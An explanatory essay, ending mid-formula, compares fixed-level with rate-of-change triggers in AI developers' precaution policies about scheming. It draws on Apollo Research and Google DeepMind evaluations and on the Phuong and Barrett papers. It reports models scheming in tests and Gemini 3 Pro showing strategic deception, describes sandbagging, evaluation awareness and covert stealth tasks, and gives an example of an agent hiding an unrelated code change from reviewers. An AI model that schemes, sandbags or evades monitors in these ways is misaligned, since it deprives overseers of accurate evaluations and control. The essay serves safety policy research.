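# Rate-of-change triggers versus level triggers for precaution about AI scheming

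## Scheming, its precursors and what a trigger is for

Scheming, in AI safety research, means an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Companies that build the most capable models test new ones for abilities that scheming would require, such as telling a test apart from real use, and some have published policies under which certain results lead to extra precautions. A trigger is the part of such a policy that connects a result to a response. A level trigger starts the response when a test score reaches a fixed value. A rate trigger starts it when the score rises faster than a set speed between generations, meaning successive major releases from the same developer. Company policies tend to use level triggers, mostly without arguing for them, so much of the debate is implicit in the wording of the rules.

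### Why developers test for precursors

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a scheming system as one that is misaligned, covert and strategic. A misaligned system has goals that differ from those its developers intended. A covert system hides those goals, and sometimes its abilities, from human overseers, and may behave well when it expects to be watched. A strategic system works through plans of several steps. Earlier writers used the word "scheming" only for models that scheme during training, but Balesni and colleagues also apply it to models that begin only once they are in use. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) defines scheming in nearly the same words.

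Scheming is hard to measure because it involves concealment. A model that can hide unwanted goals may look the same on a test of good behaviour as a model that has none, so its developers may not know to correct it. Evaluators therefore also test for abilities and tendencies that researchers think scheming requires. A model's precursor score is its result on tests of one such ability or tendency.

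Balesni and colleagues write the risk as a product:

P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(the outcome follows, if it does)

A factor close to zero keeps the whole product close to zero, so a developer who can show that a model is unable to scheme need not settle what the model would choose to do. But suppose the first factor goes from 0.01 to 0.5 over a few generations while the other two stay put. The risk is then fifty times larger. (Those figures are invented. Balesni and colleagues thought real estimates would very likely be miscalibrated, and they considered the science behind the middle factor too young to carry a safety argument.)

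They single out the ability to do scheming reasoning. The model has to infer that someone with opposing goals can affect its success through oversight, and then act on that by playing along for the time being, evading or disabling the oversight, or changing the other party's goals. They treat this ability as a prerequisite for all harmful behaviour from scheming models.

Precursor tests can be ordinary tasks. *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes two from Apollo Research, an evaluation group that specialises in scheming. In one, the model must write an email containing a particular word, but a filter garbles that word. To succeed, the model has to notice that something is altering its output, find the list of blocked words and edit it. In the other, the model orders supplies for a gender reveal party. It has to read the doctor's result and keep it from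 the user, which includes deleting two emails. Neither task involves wrongdoing. They test whether a model can reason about itself and about what somebody else knows, but the scores only weakly predicted results on Apollo's later, more direct tests.

### Ability and tendency

Situational awareness is a model's ability to find out and use facts about itself, its testing and its deployment. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) gives an example. In one staged scenario, a model could copy itself over its planned successor, but the file standing in for the successor was far too small. Models checked the file size, concluded that the file could not contain a real model, and judged the scenario implausible.

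Stealth is a model's ability to act undetected by basic oversight. For example, a coding agent assigned to fix one bug might slip an unrelated change into the same update and describe it so that a reviewer skimming the log would miss it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness together.

Propensity is how often a model does something when it has the chance, as opposed to whether it can. A model that conceals a failed test from its user in 3 runs out of 100 has a 3% propensity to do so in that setting.

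Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, make the distinction more exact. Capability shows in how behaviour changes as the task gets harder, for example as a sum gains more digits, and propensity shows in how behaviour changes with the incentives, for example when the model sees signs of monitoring. They call the two conceptually independent, so the scores need not change together. Ruan and colleagues try to separate them by experiment. To measure propensity, they give an agent an ordinary task without a long-term goal or without a hint about how to pursue one. To measure capability, they supply the goal, the hints or both, and see whether the agent can carry out a covert plan.

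Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, is a real case in which the scores diverged. Apollo Research compared a pre-release snapshot with the released version. When the testers did not push the model towards a goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the snapshot. When they told it that nothing but its goal mattered, the overall rate did not change significantly. The results suggest that whatever Anthropic changed made the model less inclined to scheme but no less able, though Apollo is wary of this interpretation because even the strongly worded tests mix ability with inclination. A model that schemes in 70% of runs may be no more capable of scheming than one that schemes in 30%.

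More troublingly, ability and propensity scores can also diverge because a model can tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, study evaluation awareness, the part of situational awareness that involves telling tests from real use. They treat it as a capability and set aside the separate propensity to consider whether a situation is a test and act on the answer. A model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason, or badly because it expects no real consequences. A rise in situational awareness can therefore lower a measured propensity while the model's conduct in real use stays the same. A trigger based only on the propensity score would then fail to fire just when the abilities behind scheming were growing. Ability scores can also mislead, because a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Where larger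 models generally score higher, Balesni and colleagues would investigate any sudden drop or plateau.

### Steps on the way to scheming

A single score does not show how close a model is to a dangerous capability. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) describe a series of "precursory capabilities", an idea they take from the event trees that engineers use in nuclear safety. These are "but for" skills, meaning that a given action is impossible without them. In their comparison, a thief who wants to empty a vault needs to be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which in turn requires hand-eye coordination. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault. The series runs through zones of increasing danger to a red line, where the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

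Pistillo and Stix illustrate the steps toward scheming with a list they don't claim is complete. It starts with a model that can reason about itself and achieve goals. Next, the model can reason that oversight may exist and that others can affect it, and then that others hold power over it and have different goals from its own. Later, it can reason that discovery would hurt its chances and that it needs to evade or disable oversight. The next steps are actions: achieving goals covertly, lying about its abilities, faking good values in tests, and then managing this under strong oversight. At the last step, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing. Later steps depend on earlier ones, since a model cannot reason about undermining other people's oversight before it can reason that other people affect it.

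Pistillo and Stix argue that early warning would give governments and researchers more time to prepare. Under the arrangements they reviewed in 2024, governments learned about dangerous abilities late, often only when a model went on sale. If developers reported each step towards such an ability as soon as internal tests found it, government AI safety institutes could update their plans, and researchers would have time to evaluate the risk, develop safety measures and put safeguards in place. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) applies the idea to company policies, where the steps would replace loosely worded thresholds as the conditions for action. The scheme as written uses level triggers, because a model has either reached a step or not. This is an inference from the scheme's design, and Pistillo and Stix do not themselves argue against rate triggers.

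Pistillo also sets out the main objection. Nobody understands AI capabilities well enough to specify the ladder, and progress is so fast that any agreed version would soon be out of date, since an international standard typically takes about three years. The reply is to start with what experts already agree on, through a faster-moving industry body, and revise from there. This addresses slow standard-setting better than it addresses the lack of knowledge. *Declare and Justify* (2024) expands on that second problem, arguing that there are no good methods for establishing that one capability must arise before another, and that if a supposed precursor is not necessary, a developer can build a dangerous model without ever seeing the warning sign. Even a true precursor may help little. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes how the gap between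 precursor and danger can be smaller than evaluators expected, so that the danger arrives before the next scheduled test, or how a common cause can produce both at once. Without a gap, neither a rate-of-change trigger nor a level trigger gives warning.

### What a trigger consists of

Pistillo describes company safety policies as combining conditions that the company defines in advance with a commitment to act once a model meets them. To compare level and rate triggers, it helps to split the condition into a measurement and a rule for interpreting it. A trigger then consists of the measurement, the rule, and a response fixed in advance. A level trigger and a rate trigger can use the same measurement and response and differ only in the rule.

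The measurement can be where and how widely a behaviour appears, rather than a test score. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses this approach in five warning levels above normal. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats, and lists scheming among seven indicators to watch. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 5 means that control measures have failed. The levels are meant to help technical staff and executives agree on their responses before a critical threshold is crossed. Early agreement matters because a developer with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous result favourably.

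A trigger can prompt two kinds of response, added caution and research investment. Added caution means more monitoring and tighter deployment, such as fewer permissions for the model or fewer users. At the extreme, it means halting further development. Research investment means putting people and computing power into unsolved problems, such as how to detect a hidden goal.

The forms of scheming reasoning that Balesni and colleagues distinguish show why caution and research are not substitutes. Some models may reason about scheming in text that a person or another AI system can read. A developer can deal with that by adding monitoring, which it can do fairly quickly. Other models may disguise the reasoning, or do all of it in internal computations that leave no text. In 2024 Balesni and colleagues judged that monitoring could not reliably catch deliberate underperformance by a model of this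 last type, and pointed to research on models' internals as a possible way forward. A developer facing such a model could still restrict its use, but would have no reliable monitor to turn on. Research therefore has to start earlier than caution, on less evidence, and a rule that suits one may suit the other badly.

### Where the two rules disagree

As an invented example, suppose a precursor score runs from 0 to 100. The level trigger fires when the score reaches 60, the trigger level, L. The rate trigger fires when the score rises by more than 20 points in one generation.

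| Generation | Score | Rise | Level trigger | Rate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | no | – |
| 2 | 24 | 4 | no | no |
| 3 | 46 | 22 | no | fires |
| 4 | 62 | 16 | fires | no |

At generation 3 the rate trigger fires while the score is still well below L. At generation 4 the level trigger fires, although the rise has slowed. If the score had instead risen evenly from 20 to 62, by 14 points per generation, the rate trigger would never have fired.

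The two triggers can also disagree on real scores. Li and colleagues measured evaluation awareness on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of tests from real use. From older to newer models, Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87, Anthropic's from 0.76 to 0.88 and 0.89, and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.80 and 0.83. With a level threshold of 0.90 and a rate threshold of 0.10 per release, both chosen only for illustration, the level trigger fires for none of the three companies, while the rate trigger fires for Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's series starts with a small Haiku model and ends with a large Opus model, so part of its increase may reflect size.

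To compare the two rules, we need to know the danger level T, the score at which scheming could cause serious harm. T is usually unknown in practice, but suppose that in the invented example it is 75, generations arrive six months apart, and generation 5 passes 75. Lead time is the time from when a trigger fires to when the score reaches T. The rate trigger fires at generation 3 and gives twelve months of lead time, while the level trigger gives six.

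Whether six months is enough depends on the response time, which is the time needed to put the triggered precaution or research in place. If extra monitoring takes three months and a research project takes nine, the level trigger fires in time for the monitoring but too late for the research, which counts as a miss. The rate trigger fires in time for both. On the even climb, with generation 5 at 76, the level trigger still gives six months, which is enough for the monitoring, but the rate trigger misses altogether.

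Now suppose that the score flattens at 62 and no later model comes near 75. Both triggers were then false alarms, and the harm they did depends on what they set off. Months of restricted deployment cost the developer revenue and deprive users of a tool, and that time can't be recovered. Research that began on a false alarm also costs money, but it may produce methods that are useful for a later model.

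## Triggers set at a fixed score

Let S(n) be the precursor score of generation n. A level trigger with trigger level L fires at generation n when

S(n) ≥ L

and the score of the previous generation, S(n − 1), plays no part. With L at 60, a model that scores 62 sets off the response whether its predecessor scored 20 or 61.

Real rules are more complicated than a single fixed score. A developer who thinks that harmful scheming takes both stealth and situational awareness may set a level for each and respond only when a model reaches both. Under that rule, a model with perfect situational awareness but no stealth triggers no response. The level can also be a written description of an ability instead of a number, in which case somebody has to decide whether a model fits it. The clearest example for scheming, in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, combines levels for different abilities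 and describes them in words.

### Google DeepMind's tracked level

Most thresholds in the framework are Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One of the two so far covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The other, the Stealth and Situational Awareness level, applies to a model whose skill at reasoning from goals to means gives it enough of both abilities that, without additional safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

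The words "cannot rule out" mean that a model is at the tracked level unless Google DeepMind can show that it could not undermine control. Under the framework, the company can also test more often when progress speeds up, but speed alone does not put a model at that level. The definition concerns only the model being assessed, so it works as a level trigger. That is an inference from the wording, since the framework contains no argument for fixed levels over rates.

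Once a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind commits to periodic assessments of the misalignment risk that remains after safeguards. These can include the model's propensities, its abilities and the company's defences against it. They also cover high-risk uses inside Google, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. If the remaining risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning during high-risk work. Someone with authority at the company must accept the remaining risk before an external release or a high-risk internal use, but further development of the model requires only adequate security.

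The response at the tracked level is lighter than the one at a critical level. At a critical level, the company also writes a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use), recommends a specific grade of security, and sets alert thresholds that give earlier notice.

Google DeepMind can release a model at the tracked level without new safeguards if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities needed for significant harm from misalignment. The response to an ability-based trigger can therefore depend on a judgement about propensity, the factor that Balesni and colleagues were unwilling to rely on.

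Before April 2026, misalignment was an exploratory part of the framework, with two critical levels for what Google DeepMind called instrumental reasoning. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines Level 1 in almost the same words as the later tracked level. It defines Level 2 as a model that might undermine control even while people or systems monitor its relevant outputs, including its reasoning notes. The company considered the research too new to set explicit criteria for accepting risk at either level, so a model could have reached Level 1 without any rule about what had to happen next.

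Version 3.1 fixed that for Level 1, which it also lowered from severe to significant harm, but it has no counterpart to Level 2. That is a loss for anyone planning research, because Level 2 would have marked the point at which monitoring, the framework's example of a safeguard for models at the tracked level, stops being enough. The periodic assessments may well address that question, but no fixed threshold now requires them to.

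### The argument from inability

The tests behind these levels come from Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers that appeared in 2025 and again in conference proceedings in July 2026. Their argument has the following steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs basic situational awareness and also top human-level stealth, which they take to mean the 95th percentile of human ability.
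2. The tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.
3. The model therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming, even if it is misaligned.

In terms of Balesni and colleagues' product, this amounts to showing that the ability factor is close to zero.

Phuong and colleagues give two reasons for the first step. A model has to understand its own situation to choose a strategy that would work in it. It also has to get past oversight, and they expect companies to oversee AI systems at least as closely as employees, through measures such as code review and security monitoring. Such oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so Phuong and colleagues infer that an AI system would need comparable skill.

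For the second step, Phuong and colleagues built five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests. Each stealth test gives the model an ordinary office task, such as handling email or answering customers, and explicit instructions to pursue a secret second goal while an automated monitor watches. The tests therefore measure ability rather than propensity. The monitor cannot read the model's reasoning, because the argument has to hold without that safeguard. In the situational awareness tests, the model works as an agent on a simulated computer, where an unexplained feature of its own set-up gets in the way of its task. Success rose sharply when the researchers told models about the relevant settings, which suggests that the tests measure awareness and not just skill with computers.

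A model passes a situational awareness test if it succeeds in more than 20% of attempts. To pass a stealth test, it must outscore the better half of the people who tried the same task. Phuong and colleagues chose this bar, which is lower than the 95th percentile in the argument, because their human groups were small, with only five people on two of the tests. They treat the argument as valid for a model and its immediate successors as long as the model passes fewer than 80% of the tests in at least one of the two sets, which means fewer than nine of the eleven situational awareness tests or fewer than four of the five stealth tests.

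If used as a trigger, this would fire only when a model reached both cut-offs. A model that passed all eleven situational awareness tests but only three of the five stealth tests would still count as unable to scheme harmfully.

Phuong and colleagues tested seven models, including versions of Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No model passed more than three of the eleven situational awareness tests or more than two of the five stealth tests, and all seven failed the same four situational awareness tests on every attempt. The researchers were surprised that in one stealth test, two Gemini models secretly instructed to steer people toward the weaker candidate in a hiring decision did at least as well as human researchers with the same instructions.

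The paper calls the exact cut-offs "inevitably somewhat arbitrary", but the verdict on these models is the same at the other pass marks it considers. The best model would have passed four situational awareness tests with a pass mark of 10% instead of 20%, and two with a pass mark of 40%. For stealth, other pass marks would have given three of five or one of five. Three stealth tests is one short of the cut-off, but a model would also have to pass nine situational awareness tests. The exact choice of cut-off will matter for a model that passes eight or nine of those.

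### The Gemini scores so far

Google DeepMind has run the tests on several of its models. The counts below for the Gemini 2.5 models are sums of the individual results that Phuong and colleagues report, and those for Gemini 3 Pro come from its safety report.

| Model | Situational awareness tests passed | Stealth tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 11 | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 11 | 2 of 5 |
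| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Cut-off | 9 of 11 | 4 of 5 |

The scores in the stealth column are not directly comparable, because Deep Think has no result on the hiring test and Google DeepMind ran four stealth tests on Gemini 3 Pro instead of five. An 80% cut-off is harder to reach with four tests, because a model would have to pass them all (three of four is only 75%).

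In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Level 1 of instrumental reasoning. The model scored much like the Gemini 2.5 models overall, but notably higher on two situational awareness tests and much lower on one stealth test. The number of tests passed changes only when a model crosses a pass mark, so it does not reflect those two gains when Gemini 3 Pro is compared with Deep Think, which had already passed both tests. Similarly, success on one situational awareness test rose from 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 78% for Deep Think, but each result counts as one pass.

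The same report includes a case where the inability argument influenced a judgement about a real model. External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts reviewed the finding and accepted that the behaviour might affect users in rare situations, but they judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

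That reasoning depends on the low score reflecting what the model can do. Phuong and colleagues took no measures against sandbagging. Google DeepMind looked for it in Gemini 3 Pro, using automated checks and reading transcripts, and found no examples. In several transcripts, however, the model clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment. That recognition is one of the things a model would need in order to underperform on purpose, so as situational awareness grows, failed tests become weaker evidence that a model is unable to scheme.

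Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks at the time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the company reported gains over Gemini 3 Pro in machine learning research and misalignment, but judged the model too inconsistent to qualify for a critical level. The company published no detailed scores, so the table cannot include this step.

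By October 2026 Google DeepMind had changed how it presents this kind of evidence. The Gemini 3 Pro report covered its stealth and situational awareness tests in about three pages. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on loss of control, which assesses the tracked level separately from the critical levels and includes an eleven-page general assessment of loss-of-control risk and an assessment of the model's alignment. Version 3.1 names these kinds of evidence for models at the tracked level, though a company could just as well collect them for a model below it.

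### After the trigger has fired

A level trigger divides scores into two groups and does not distinguish between scores in the same group. On the invented scale from before, the trigger level L is 60 and the danger level T is 75. If successive generations score 62, 66 and 90, the trigger fires at 62 and gives the same reading at 66 and 90, so there is no new signal when the score passes the danger level.

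Phuong and colleagues deliberately kept their tests fairly easy so that failure would be strong evidence of inability. Success therefore proves little, and they say that a model which passes does not necessarily pose a real threat. Scores below the cut-offs support a reassuring conclusion, but a developer whose model scores above them learns mainly that it needs a different argument, either that its safeguards would stop a scheming model or that the model can be trusted not to scheme.

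In Google DeepMind's tests of hacking ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, and Gemini 3 Pro reached it again. Gemini 3 Pro solved eleven of the twelve hardest challenges in the older set, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, so those challenges could measure almost no further progress. Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned a harder set of thirteen challenges, each simulating a complete attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, and on that basis the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level.

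A developer can keep a level trigger informative by adding a harder test with a new level, or by specifying a series of levels in advance, as Pistillo and Stix propose. Both require work before a model reaches the first level. For the tracked level, Google DeepMind chose periodic risk assessments instead. These can consider far more than a score, but they replace a rule that anybody could apply with the company's own judgement.

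When a new model does not reach a threshold that an earlier model reached, it is hard to tell whether the risk has fallen. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Gemini 3 Pro did not, although Gemini 3 Pro did better on some biology questions. In the meantime, Google DeepMind had revised its framework to focus more directly on expected harm in the real world. The company sensibly kept its safeguards in place as a precaution, since a change in how risk is assessed is weak evidence that the risk has gone away.

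### Deriving the level from a threat model

The best reason to prefer a fixed level is that a developer can derive it from an account of how harm would occur. Google DeepMind names sabotage of code, research and decisions as the main threats from a misaligned model. Phuong and colleagues base their cut-offs on what a model would need to carry out this sabotage. A rate has no such link to harm. Over the same period, rises from 5 to 25 and from 60 to 80 are equally fast, but if the danger level is 75, only the model that reaches 80 is dangerous.

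The link has to be sound, however, and Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that it was not well supported. A team of six spent about four person-months on the review, using a method for assessing safety arguments in high-risk industries, and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They considered the published argument more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, but disputed its central premise that severe harm requires top human-level stealth.

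Barrett and colleagues give two accidents as counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth. They conclude that a single change that passes ordinary checks can do severe harm if it reaches a sufficiently privileged system.

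These accidents are an imperfect guide to scheming, because neither involved anyone trying to evade oversight, and a saboteur would still have to get a harmful change past people who might be looking for one. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the $1 billion that Barrett and colleagues use as a mark of severe harm. CrowdStrike's does not, and that accident bears directly on how much stealth a saboteur needs. If a careless change can get through ordinary review, a deliberate change that looks careless might too, and it's not obvious that only the top 5% of people could write one.

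Barrett and colleagues also found less evidence for the premise than its labels suggest. The claim about oversight of employees rests on a short paragraph, which they describe as an intuitive analogy, with no case studies or data. The works that Phuong and colleagues cite on situational awareness support the view that it comes in degrees and matters for safety, but do not establish that a "basic" amount is the minimum for severe harm.

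Another objection is that harm can build up over several models. Barrett and colleagues describe how a model already in use could weaken a company's safety systems, either on purpose or because staff come to rely on it too much, and how a later model could exploit that weakness. Tests of whether one model could cause severe harm by itself do not cover this case.

If these criticisms are right, the danger level is lower than Phuong and colleagues assumed, and a trigger at their cut-offs might fire too late. The tests are easy, which gives some protection, because a model should pass them well before it can scheme in a real company. The criticisms also address only one derivation, and somebody could produce a better one. Until then, a cut-off of 80% is a convention, much as a rate of 20 points per generation would be, and a fixed level does not yet have its main advantage.

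### Checking the result from outside

Phuong and colleagues released their tests as open source and published the pass marks and cut-offs, so anyone with sufficient access to a model can check whether it passes nine of eleven. Barrett and colleagues credit Google DeepMind's public disclosure with making their external review possible. A fixed, published threshold also makes it harder for a company to interpret a bad result generously.

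But the company applies a slightly different rule from the one outsiders can check. The framework gives no number for the tracked level, only the description containing "cannot rule out", and two competent people could disagree about whether a given model fits it. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the safety case influenced the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was purely research. They also found no definition of severe harm in the safety case, and no statement of whether "AI model" meant the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails.

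They also did not find out what "internal deployment" covered. It could mean a few research teams, or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees and the products they maintain, such as Android and Chrome. The amount of stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it and on what it can reach, so the same trigger score might be safe in one part of the company and dangerous in another.

These are failures of disclosure and definition, and they would affect a rate trigger at least as much. To check a rate trigger, an outsider would need published scores for two model generations instead of one, from tests run in the same way. Google DeepMind gave no detailed figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rise from Gemini 3 Pro.

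### Judging each model by itself

A level trigger needs only one measurement, so it works for a developer's first model and for a model with no obvious predecessor. It also avoids disputes over which earlier model to compare against. Gemini 3 Pro passed one more situational awareness test than Gemini 2.5 Pro but no more than Deep Think, and it is debatable which comparison is right. Under a level trigger set at nine of the eleven tests, the choice doesn't matter, because Gemini 3 Pro passed only three.

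A level trigger also leaves a developer free to improve its testing. In the hacking tests, Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro longer runs and better tools than earlier models. The company acknowledged that this prevents a strict comparison, but said it cares more about measuring the newest models accurately than about keeping the method constant. That is the right priority for a level trigger, but with a rate trigger, part of the measured rise would come from the better tools.

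In practice, earlier models still matter, because developers don't run every test on every version. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if general performance has increased materially since the last full assessment and the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Similarly, its stealth and situational awareness results for Gemini 3 Pro come from an earlier version that it considered close enough to the final one. If such a comparison misses an important change, the developer doesn't run the test that would have set off the trigger.

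Phuong and colleagues also extend their conclusion to a model's immediate successors, which are untested. Barrett and colleagues object that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase the abilities that the argument relies on the model lacking. They want the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

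How long a reassuring result lasts depends on how fast scores are rising. If a series of models passes three of eleven situational awareness tests and gains two per generation, it reaches the cut-off of nine after three generations. If it gains six per generation, it reaches the cut-off with the next release. A level trigger treats both cases the same when the score is three.

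## Triggers set on the speed of increase

A rate trigger treats those two series differently. In its simplest form, it fires at generation n when

S(n) − S(n − 1) > R

where R is the set speed. If R is four tests per generation, a gain of six sets off the response and a gain of two does not, however high or low the score is.

A developer who sets a trigger on the speed of increase has to decide which scores to compare, over what period and on what scale. Each decision can change whether the same models set off the trigger.

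### Four meanings of rate

Someone who says that a score is rising fast may have any of four quantities in mind:

- The jump is the gain from one generation to the next.
- The slope is the average gain over several generations, usually the gradient of the straight line that best fits their scores.
- The distance above trend is the gap between a model's score and the score that an earlier line predicts for it.
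- The change in slope is the recent slope divided by an earlier one, so a value of 2 means that progress has doubled in speed.

In the invented series below, the score rises by 4 points per generation, except for one rise of 14. The slope covers the latest three generations, and the earlier line runs through generations 1 to 3.

| Generation | Score | Jump | Slope | Distance above trend | Change in slope |
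|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 42 | 14 | 9 | 10 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 46 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

At generation 4, all four measures are high. At generation 5, the jump is back to 4, but the slope and the change in slope stay high until generation 6 because their window still contains the big rise. The distance above trend stays at 10 for as long as the score keeps gaining 4 points per generation. A trigger on distance would therefore keep firing long after progress had returned to its old pace, unless the developer drew a new trend line.

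A score that climbs by 9 points in every generation has a slope as high as the one at generation 4 in the table. But because its rate is constant, its distance above trend is 0 and its change in slope, measured as a ratio, is 1. A score that speeds up from 0.5 to 1.5 points per generation has tripled its slope but still rises slowly.

For scheming, the slope is the most direct guide to how soon a precursor score could become dangerous. The distance above trend and the change in slope show that a forecast has failed, which matters to a developer who timed its precautions by that forecast. The jump shows how much the score can change between rounds of tests.

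### Per generation, per year or per unit of compute

A rate also needs a unit. Suppose four successive models score 20, 38, 46 and 58, and the developer increases training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) by a different factor each time.

| Step | Time taken | Growth in compute | Points per generation | Points per year | Points per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
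| 20 to 38 | 18 months | 64× | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| 38 to 46 | 3 months | 16× | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| 46 to 58 | 8 months | 4× | 12 | 18 | 6 |

A trigger set at 15 points per generation fires only for the rise from 20 to 38. One set at 25 points per year fires only for the rise from 38 to 46, and one set at 5 points per doubling of compute fires only for the rise from 46 to 58.

A rate per generation is the easiest to apply because developers test at releases anyway, but the measured rate depends on how they divide their progress into releases. If the developer had released an intermediate model during the first 18 months, the tests could have shown two rises of 9 points instead of one of 18, and the trigger would not have fired.

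A rate per year is harder to dilute in this way, and it is easier to compare with a response time in months. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that more frequent releases can look like faster progress. One version of the analysis therefore interpolates scores for the days between record-setting models.

The rate of increase per doubling of compute helps separate progress due to larger training runs from progress due to better methods. In the table, the developer gained the most per doubling in the last step, which suggests a better method. But this rate is a poor guide to urgency because it is the same whether a doubling takes a month or a year. Outsiders can also seldom calculate it, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used for their newest models.

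Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists among its past changes an October 2024 rule that called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Effective compute counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. If it grows ninefold in a year, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months. If progress doubles in speed, the same increase takes 3.8 months, so tests come more often even if nobody notices the acceleration. The current policy uses the calendar instead, with a risk report every three to six months and an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model.

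The choice of models matters as much as the unit. Revenue figures in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* illustrate why. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it grew. A precursor score that combines models from several developers could accelerate for the same reason, so it makes sense to compare generations from the same developer.

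### The scale problem

A level trigger works on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. If f is strictly increasing, then S ≥ L exactly when f(S) ≥ f(L). A developer can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, and as long as it converts L in the same way, the same models set off the trigger. But rescaling can change which models set off a trigger based on differences between scores.

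Take percentages. Statisticians often convert a success rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

| Rise | In percentage points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | 0.40 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 0.81 |

All three rises are equal in percentage points. In log-odds, the rises from 10% and from 80% are also equal, because log-odds are symmetric between success and failure, but the rise from 45% is only half as large.

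Which of two rises is larger can depend on whether they are measured in percentage points or log-odds. A rise from 45% to 57% is 12 percentage points but only 0.48 in log-odds, while a rise from 10% to 20% is 10 points and 0.81 in log-odds. A rate trigger set at 11 points therefore fires only for the first rise, and one set at 0.6 in log-odds fires only for the second.

Acceleration also depends on the scale. If four model generations score 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, the gains are 7, 15 and 23 percentage points, so the speed of increase more than triples. In log-odds, each gain is close to 1, so there is almost no acceleration.

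Google DeepMind's results raise the same difficulty. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, the score on one situational awareness test rose from 22% to 78%. That is an increase of 56 percentage points, or 2.5 in log-odds, but the number of tests passed did not change.

One way to choose a scale is item response theory, a method from educational testing that Epoch AI uses to combine benchmarks. It estimates an ability θ for each AI model, along with a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question (how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones), so that

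P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

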